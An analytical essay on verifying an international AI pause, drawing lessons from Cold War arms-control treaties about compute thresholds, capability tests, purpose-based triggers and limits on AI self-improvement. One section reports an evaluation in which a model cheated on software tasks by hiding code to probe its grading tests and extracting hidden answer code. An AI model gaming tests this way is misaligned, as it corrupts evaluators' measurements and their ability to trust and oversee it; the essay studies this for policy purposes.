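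At Krasnoyarsk, the United States could withhold a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Washington gave up little by withholding it, so the threat was credible. It had nothing comparable to withhold in the INF dispute. It imposed economic measures on companies involved in the Russian missile programme and began research on a missile of its own in late 2017, three years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. Iklé's concern about allies also proved relevant. Anderson and Nelson observe that European governments had asked for American missiles in the 1970s to counter the SS-20, but did not ask for any to counter the 9M729. Germany's foreign minister said he would oppose hosting new nuclear missiles.

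Anderson and Nelson put part of the blame for the INF Treaty's end on its rigidity. It had unlimited duration but no regular review, no procedure for adapting to new technology and no inspections after 2001. They cite US Air Force intelligence reports, which do not cover allied countries, to show that five countries were pursuing intermediate-range ballistic missiles in 1999 but only China had deployed them. By 2017 six states had them. Their argument is compatible with that of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because a treaty can become deeper after signature. As Russia's neighbours acquired these missiles, Russia gave up more by going without them. SDI had a similar effect on the ABM Treaty. According to Podvig and Woolf, both superpowers had recognised by 1972 that missile defences were expensive and of limited use, so they gave up little under the treaty until the United States wanted to test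 new ones.

The proposed remedies are less convincing. Anderson and Nelson recommend regular reviews, but the ABM Treaty had one every five years and a commission that met twice a year, and the 1988 review did not resolve the radar dispute. A review also could not have persuaded China to give up its missiles. Their call for inspections that last as long as the treaty is more convincing, but Podvig and Woolf point out that the INF inspections verified the elimination of existing missiles and were not designed to measure new ones. Inspectors would also have needed access to new missiles and test records.

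### Why negotiators accept vague terms

Many early compliance concerns between the two superpowers came from vague or ambiguous language, according to Podvig and Woolf. The negotiators could write more precisely, as their formula for the power of large radars shows, but they had reasons not to do so elsewhere. Sometimes the other side would not accept anything clearer, as happened with Agreed Statement D.

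A government can also reveal a secret by proposing a precise term. If it proposes a limit on a particular kind of laser, it shows that it has thought about building one. Negotiators may prefer a loose term because it leaves their own side room for weapons that its engineers have not yet designed. A vague promise, such as the one in 1997 to discuss fast interceptors, is also easier to present to a domestic audience.

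Negotiators can leave an ambiguous obligation to be clarified later, and the Standing Consultative Commission sometimes did clarify one, as in the 1978 statement on missile-defence testing. But both sides must then agree again, and by that time one of them may have a weapon it does not want restricted, as the United States did in the 1990s talks on theatre defences.

Precision also has drawbacks. A numerical limit gives each side an incentive to build right up to it, as Russia did with the RS-26 missile. Lists become outdated, and broad definitions can cover things nobody meant to ban, such as armed drones. Exact limits also require exact measurement, which neither superpower had for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Each additional definition takes time to negotiate, and the weapons programmes continue in the meantime.

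Precise obligations are useful because they limit what a government can do alone. In 1988, Nitze told the Senate that he had high confidence in the INF Treaty's verification, relying on the clarity of the text as well as the inspections. With a clear text, intelligence agencies know what to look for and allies can judge an accusation for themselves. Compromise is still possible, and the parties to START found a way around a strict rule when both wanted one. But Russia needed American cooperation to bring the RS-24 within START, whereas the Reagan administration could announce its broad reading of the ABM Treaty without asking the Soviet Union.

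## Training compute as an AI pause trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A trigger based on it would let a government end its pause if a rival used more than an agreed number of operations to train a model. As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the parties would not have to argue about intentions. They would still have to agree on which operations count and estimate each other's totals from a distance.

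### What carries over from arms control

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws methods for AI from arms control, such as ways to work out what a rival can observe and how much an inspection reveals. Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, does not think the strategic situation is the same. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no comparable reason to pause.

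Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy, raised further objections to the nuclear analogy in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay. According to Minval Politika's partial Russian text, *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial incentives develop most AI. Nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is entering almost every part of the economy. Nuclear material is much easier to track than AI components. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model.

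Private companies make it harder to say whose conduct would end a pause. The Soviet government built the Krasnoyarsk radar itself, so it could not claim ignorance of it. But a company might start a large training run without telling its government, which could then deny the run in good faith. The trigger needs a rule on whether a government is responsible for every developer on its territory, and for its own companies when they rent computers abroad.

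*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often conflate. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody within a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under an arms control treaty, governments check each other's compliance with agreed limits. A pause that binds private developers would need both kinds. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governments should learn to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks. At the very least, a government cannot promise that its companies will stop if it has no legal power to stop them.

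War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that AI companies depend on distributing their models quickly and widely, while nuclear-armed states keep their weapons in military custody. So a large data centre would not be suspicious in itself, even during a pause.

The ease of copying matters most after a breach. Once the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, the United States could see whether it had done so. A government that agreed to delete a model could secretly keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. This weakens any trigger based on possessing a model and is a good reason to base the trigger on training instead, because training comes earlier and needs equipment that outsiders can find.

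### The case for watching large training runs

Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Neither country could carry out a training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers unless the run was declared in advance and monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare their reports with inventories of chips and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would decide beforehand which breaches were significant and what the consequences would be.

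Daley argues for using compute because a large training run is an industrial event, requiring thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and coordination among many people. Like radar construction under the ABM Treaty, a training run can produce evidence before it is complete, but it may last only months, so the evidence has to arrive much sooner. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives a rival information but no warning.

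In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose compute as the trigger for a pause. They accept that it is an indirect proxy for danger, but prefer it because developers cannot train leading models without it, regulators can quantify it, and a limit lets them intervene before a dangerous ability appears.

The agreement Daley describes demands less than a pause. It lets both sides keep building more powerful models as long as they declare the largest runs, and he calls the compute threshold a warning indicator, not a measure of capability. A government unsure whether its run will cross the threshold can declare it anyway. Under a conditional pause, a run above the threshold releases the other side from its promise, so an error of a few per cent in estimating compute could restart the race. Even the milder agreement depends on both governments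 wanting fewer surprises, and Daley recognises that a leader who expected a small advantage to become decisive would have little reason to join.

### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose the trigger is 10²⁶ FLOP for one training run, a figure that also appeared in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The model in this example is invented for illustration. It has 10¹² parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and the developer trains it on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers commonly estimate the compute with this formula:

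training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 per cent below the limit of 10²⁶.

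The developer then improves the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software reinforces whatever led to success. This stage takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If "training run" covers both stages, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the rival may end its pause. If it covers only the first stage, the developer has complied. If the two governments read the term differently, they have a textual dispute.

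Stating that reinforcement learning counts would not fully resolve the ambiguity. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, the same as when a customer uses the model. Suppose the model learns from one attempt in four. For each token it learns from, it generates four, which takes eight operations per parameter, and the learning takes another six. Learning is then six-fourteenths of the compute in this stage, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parties count the learning but treat generating the attempts as ordinary use of the model, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly under the limit.

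Even the first stage has two possible totals. To save memory, engineers often let chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat every prediction, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and the first stage alone comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The formula leaves out this repeated work because the work does not improve the model. A clause that limited the operations "performed" would presumably count it.

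| What the agreement counts | Total in FLOP | Position against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, by the formula | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| First stage and reinforcement learning, without the generated attempts | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| First stage and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above |
| First stage, including repeated calculations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above |

"Parameters" also needs a definition, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth of them, counting only those would put the first stage at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the limit.

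The parties would also have to decide whether to count compute that a model had used before the pause. If they did not, a developer could add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to an old model and remain far below the limit. If they did, a model that had already used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use only 10²⁵ more, and if the other side's best model had already used 3 × 10²⁶, it could not be trained any further. A government with a less powerful model would probably want earlier compute to count, and its rival would probably want it excluded.

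### How existing texts count

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts training compute cumulatively. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. According to an explanatory recital, the count includes work meant to improve the model before release, such as the first stage of training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The reinforcement learning in the example would count under this approach.

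The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate compute either from the size of the model and its training data, as in the formula above, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁶. In the EU, a developer near the threshold risks some extra obligations, and it can try to rebut the presumption or go to court. Governments in a pause would have no court to go to, and a wrong classification could end the agreement.

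The guidelines use a different test for a company that modifies someone else's model, which becomes legally responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. In the example, the added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too small, at about 22 per cent of the original 9 × 10²⁵. The EU rules do not conflict, because the cumulative count is used to classify a model and the one-third test determines who is responsible for it. But if the two governments had left the counting rule open, each could cite the EU rule that suited it.

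An agreement can also limit hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor its use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit to that definition so that it would cover clusters the drafters had meant to include.

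A limit of this kind applies to capacity, measured in operations per second, rather than to the total compute a developer has used. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would take about 500 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster would not have to estimate what anyone had trained on it, because the missing registration would be the breach.

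The disadvantage is that the rule covers a great many small clusters with no connection to frontier AI, and monitors still have to find out what the registered ones are doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a much higher threshold that appears in regulatory proposals, 10²⁰ operations per second for a whole cluster, which would take roughly 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. Running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The higher threshold would therefore be easier to administer but would leave little time between discovery and breach.

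### An estimate from outside

As a second illustration, suppose the parties have settled every counting rule and one is watching a data centre in the other's territory. The watching party's analysts believe that 50,000 chips spent 60 days on a single training run. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the rated speed of an H100, so at full speed the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

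Chips never run at full speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. To estimate training compute, analysts therefore have to multiply the chips' maximum speed by their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve, but they cannot see utilisation from a satellite.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total after 60 days | Days needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
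|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 |
| 40 per cent | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 58 |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 46 |

The estimate crosses the limit at a utilisation of about 39 per cent. All three figures in the table are plausible for a large run, so the accuser and the accused could each choose one that supported their case. The date of the breach would vary by a month. The analysts also assumed that every chip was used for the same run. If a fifth of them were serving customers, the estimate at 40 per cent utilisation would drop to 8.3 × 10²⁵.

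Longer observation would do little to settle this factual dispute, because a wrong assumption about utilisation is a systematic error, like applying the Nevada formula to Soviet nuclear tests. An analyst who assumes 50 per cent utilisation when a rival's engineers achieve 35 per cent will overstate the compute used in every run at that site by more than 40 per cent.

The rival could hand over its logs, or use chips that produce cryptographic proof of the amount of work done, without revealing the training process. Daley sees promise in both but warns that records detailed enough to establish utilisation could also show a monitor how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. They could also reveal how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments,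 especially if the other side combined them with data on hiring, publications and power use.

He thinks these worries could feed on each other. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival more uncertain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first government's fear of espionage. Better analytical tools do not necessarily break this cycle, because the same tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless data.

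Daley's proposed remedy is to design monitoring so that the compliance result can be separated from all other information, and so that the inspected side can check what information leaves the building. For a compute limit, the result could in principle be just "above" or "below". He reports that researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would hold up against the intelligence services of a major power.

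How much remaining doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

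Governments could at least narrow the technical disagreements before negotiations begin. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants a similar effort for AI on a far shorter timetable, with laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists testing what each monitoring system detects and what sensitive information it reveals. The tests could include measuring utilisation in a few known training runs, which would give outside analysts a better starting point than guessing a figure between 30 and 50 per cent.

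### Why a fixed number ages

A compute limit starts to become outdated while the parties are still negotiating it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the largest run when talks began would be about half the size of the largest runs two years later.

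Once a pause is in force, the greater problem is that training methods improve. Developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a limit that never changes permits more capable models over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such advances would soon leave any fixed threshold outdated. They refer to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If h is the halving time in months and C is the compute needed at the start, the amount needed after t months is:

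C × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of 8 months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the first day of a pause would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then stay just within a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and train a model that would originally have required about 8 × 10²⁶. The study's range for the halving time was wide, from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the requirement after two years would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5 months it would be less than 4 × 10²⁴.

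*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that training efficiency improves at a steady rate. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. They attributed most of this smaller gain to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. If they are right, a compute limit might stay meaningful for several years and then become far too generous when somebody finds a better design. A clause that lowered the limit by a fixed percentage each year would lower it too fast before that discovery and too slowly after it.

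Both studies cover methods up to 2023, before companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, so neither gives a reliable rate of improvement for the methods of 2026. A pause might also slow improvement, because researchers could not test new ideas at the largest scale. Improvement would continue, though, since much of this research uses smaller runs that a 10²⁶ FLOP limit would allow.

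Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the limit using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched the best earlier results with less compute, the panel would lower the limit, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They point to the EU, where the Commission can update its threshold without a new law. Two rival governments have no such authority above them, so whatever review schedule they adopted, each reduction would need the consent of the side whose next model it might prohibit. Daley expects this to become a political contest in which some objections expose real defects in the threshold and others are attempts to end the agreement.

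In August 2026 he still thought monitoring training compute was defensible in the near term, though not permanently. Developers can now get new abilities from a finished model by letting it use more compute for each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. A government could therefore see a rival's systems become much more capable during a pause without having a training run to challenge.

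## Capability, purpose and undefined words as AI pause triggers

The parties could base the trigger on what they fear, such as a model that can do days of skilled work unaided or a project to build superintelligence, so that it covers a model that becomes more capable without further training. This would fit the purpose of the pause better than a count of operations, but the parties would have to agree on what the trigger's terms mean and who decides whether a rival has met them.

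### Three time horizons for one model

A pause might, for example, end when a rival's model reaches a time horizon of 24 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, here 50 per cent. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a 24-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person 24 hours, though the model itself need not run for that long.

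In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

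| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None published | Met |

Two governments with every record of these tests could still disagree about whether the trigger had been met, because their dispute would be about the trigger's wording. The government whose company built the model could say that a model that steals the answer has not done the task. Its rival could reply that the parties wanted to stop dangerous models, and that breaking into a grading system is a dangerous ability. Both positions are reasonable if the trigger is defined only as "a time horizon of 24 hours".

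The negotiators could write METR's standard method into the trigger, which would settle how to score cheating but leave a large measurement error. The interval under that method runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. Its upper end is eight times its lower end, compared with four times for the range American officials gave for their seismic estimates of Soviet tests. Excluding the cheating attempts made the estimate far less certain, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the parties would have to agree on those too.

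METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An overall judgement like this is probably a better guide than any of the three figures, but a trigger that relied on it would need evaluators whom both governments trusted.

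METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also depended on OpenAI for access to the model and its raw reasoning, which a rival government could not observe by satellite.

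### Two test scores for one model

A trigger could instead use a test score, but a score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on a test of unfamiliar turn-based games, where the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in the other, so a trigger set at 90 per cent would be met only in the second.

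In the lower-scoring set-up, which ARC Prize calls the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the other harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

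ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A government worried about danger would prefer the second result, since a rival would presumably use the best tools it had. But the developer can raise that score without training anything. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such an increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. The parties would have to decide whether such an increase ends the pause.

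People can also compare scores from different set-ups by mistake. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise of 92 points. Only the 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness, where the rise was 55 points. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison, although ARC Prize had published results for both set-ups. An intelligence agency that obtained a rival's internal score might not know which set-up produced it.

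A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves almost no room to record further progress. ARC Prize therefore plans harder tests, but two governments that had named a particular test in their agreement would have to negotiate each replacement. By then, one of them would probably know how its own model had scored on the new test.

### What an AI project is for

A trigger such as "developing superintelligence" or "preparing to automate AI research" avoids test scores but requires judging a developer's purpose. When Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, American analysts could check the claim against the radar's location and the angle of its face. A data centre has no comparable outward feature, because the same chips can train a medical model or a general one. The engineers may also not know in advance how capable the model will be.

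The word "superintelligence" also needs a definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two MIRI researchers, defines it as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes the fear exactly, but nobody could safely test a model against it, so an accusation would rest on a forecast of what the model could do.

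"Preparing to automate AI research" has the opposite fault, because developers are already doing it. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help, and which it says has not yet happened. If "preparing" were the trigger, either government could leave the pause on the first day by pointing to ordinary engineering at the other's companies. Limiting the trigger to full automation would avoid that, but then neither government would have the right to respond until the event it feared had happened.

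### A presumption about aim

The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by linking purpose to numerical limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Each government would have to report its own and its companies' runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before they started. Any development that broke the limits without the agency's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

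The accuser would therefore have to prove only that a run exceeded the limit, which would still require estimating its compute, and that the agency had not authorised it. The accused government could not defend the run by saying its purpose was harmless. Both sides would have accepted this rule in advance, whereas in the Krasnoyarsk dispute the Reagan administration applied a presumption that the ABM Treaty did not contain.

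Exceeding the limit would be a breach whatever the developer intended. Aim matters under Article XII, which would let a state take "protective actions" against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These could include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. The state would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions.

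For an unauthorised run above the limits, the presumption establishes the aim that Article XII requires. It does not apply when a government has hidden a cluster of chips or allowed banned research but no one has found a forbidden training run. Article XII also covers a state that "imminently intends" to act, but the presumption does not cover runs that have not begun. A state would therefore still have to judge its rival's purpose in some of the cases where it might use force.

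The presumption would also cover work with no connection to superintelligence. Suppose a group of hospitals takes an existing model with 10¹² parameters and trains it further on 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens of medical records. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this uses 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts all training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, so the hospitals would exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP by 20 per cent. Unless they had authorisation, they would be presumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

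*If Anyone Builds It* would let the agency's council authorise exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the director-general considered safe. Hospitals would still have to wait for the vote. In an urgent case, the director-general could lower a limit immediately, for up to 30 days before the council had to approve the change. A training run could therefore be lawful when it began and over the limit before it finished.

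The draft has no procedure for rebutting the assumption about aim. A government that discovered an oversized run would have to report and stop it, but the text does not state whether prompt reporting would remove the assumption. This strictness makes sense if, like the drafters, one expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because delaying a medical project then matters much less than stopping a dangerous one. Someone who thinks that outcome much less likely would want a higher limit, or at least a chance for the hospitals to explain their project.

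The same rules could miss a real effort to automate research. The draft restricts work on better methods for creating frontier models, but its definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A company could build better software around an existing model and use it to run experiments without a forbidden training run. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much such software can improve a model's performance.

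A pause between two governments would also lack the agency that the presumption relies on to authorise projects. If each government authorised its own projects, it could exempt whatever it liked. If each instead needed the other's permission, it would have to describe its most sensitive work to its rival, which could then veto it.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Another approach is to limit how fast AI improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

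Amodei also suggested a possible "speed limit" on the rate of AI self-improvement as part of global talks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha, places this third among four levels of possible cooperation with China, which run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. According to Sinha, Amodei modelled the speed limit on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that led to a freeze on missile launchers in 1972. Sinha objected that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can observe a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre.

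To calculate a rate, evaluators would have to measure something at two dates. If they used time horizons and the horizon rose from H₁ to H₂ in t months, the doubling time would be:

t / log₂(H₂/H₁)

Suppose the agreement forbids a doubling time shorter than three months. A rival's previous model had a horizon of 5 hours, and six months later its new model gets the same three horizon estimates as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the horizon is 11.3 hours, the doubling time is 5.1 months and the rival has complied. If it is 71 or 270 hours, the doubling time is 1.6 months or about one month, both well under the three-month minimum. Any disagreement about how to score the tests would therefore carry over to the doubling time.

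Even an exact doubling time would not show how much of the progress came from self-improvement, because models also improve when developers buy more chips or when people have better ideas. The parties would need a separate measure of how much of the research AI had done. If AI wrote 90 per cent of the code while people chose every experiment, one side could say that AI had done 90 per cent of the research and the other could say that people still directed all of it.

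Developers produce the detailed figures now available on automation. Anthropic's evidence, for example, combines public test results with internal data. Publishing such data is useful, but a speed limit would give developers an incentive to count work as done by humans whenever a person had approved it.

Amodei proposes that compliance be checked by embedded evaluators, members of an outside team with lasting, employee-like access to a company. He called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Later, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed. Unlike satellites, evaluators with access to logs and staff could apply one counting rule to every project.

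He compared AI evaluators to bank supervisors. Sinha replied that a bank examiner works for the regulator, while an AI company invites and contracts its evaluator and keeps a narrow power to redact. This arrangement may reassure the American public, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust it, and the US government would want equivalent access in China. Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges that compliance is difficult to verify.

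In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made speed limits one of five principles for AI legislation. The proposal now included a waiting period before a new model could help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reported that Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment.

A waiting period is easier to check than a rate because it has a first and a last day, but its other terms are open to dispute. Anthropic promised not to use a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The words "aimed at" make this a purpose test. If engineers use the model to repair software that runs all their experiments, they can call the work maintenance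 even though it speeds up research on the next model. The promise also applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so somebody has to measure capability before the waiting period can apply.

Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait would give evaluators a real chance to study each model, but it would also put a government at a greater disadvantage if its rival did not wait.

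Many people could endorse "pacing" because the word did not commit them to a specific rate. Within 48 hours of the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had supported it, and The New Indian Express observed that none of them named a rate.

### Promises without a common record

The United States and China have not yet shown they can record even a modest understanding in the same words. After the September summit, the United States called their new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other name.

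The difference in names matters little while the two sides are only exchanging views. If a later agreement let either government suspend a pause over matters within the dialogue's scope, the names would support different readings of that scope, because the American name suggests a narrow subject while the Chinese name could cover any use of AI. The two press statements differ on this point, so they would be poor evidence of a shared meaning.

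The pledge that Bessent reported, to keep a person involved in major military operations, has even weaker support, because it appears in no written statement from the talks. If one government later accused the other of letting software start an operation, the accused could deny having promised anything. A complete record of the operation would not settle the dispute, which would be about what the two presidents had said to each other.

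Trump's own remarks would not settle much either, because a government could quote whichever one suited it. The Italian newspaper Il Giornale noted that he rejected global rules at Shenzhen and was then open to common "guardrails".

### Conditions that one side judges for itself

A clearly written commitment can still depend on a judgement that only one party makes. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the risks of its models. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

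A company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor overtake it. The revised condition and a conditional pause between governments both respond to this problem. But under the revised condition, Anthropic would have to estimate how far its competitors had got with unreleased models and decide whether its own lead was "significant", while having a commercial interest in continuing.

Amodei gave broader reasons in November for opposing a halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he thought it could be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise may well be sincere, but outsiders cannot check what a company's leaders believe, so they would learn that the condition had been met only if the company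 told them.

Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's consent because the policy was a unilateral promise. A government cannot amend a treaty alone, though the Reagan administration tried to get a similar result by reinterpreting the ABM Treaty. If two governments agreed to pause AI training only while each considered its position secure, either could resume after a new intelligence estimate without amending or reinterpreting the agreement, or accusing the other of a breach.

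## Redrafting an AI pause trigger

Suppose two governments end a long summit with this sentence:

> Each party shall pause frontier AI training unless the other develops, or prepares to develop, superintelligence.

The clause is an invention, but almost every word in it could start a dispute that arms control has already produced.

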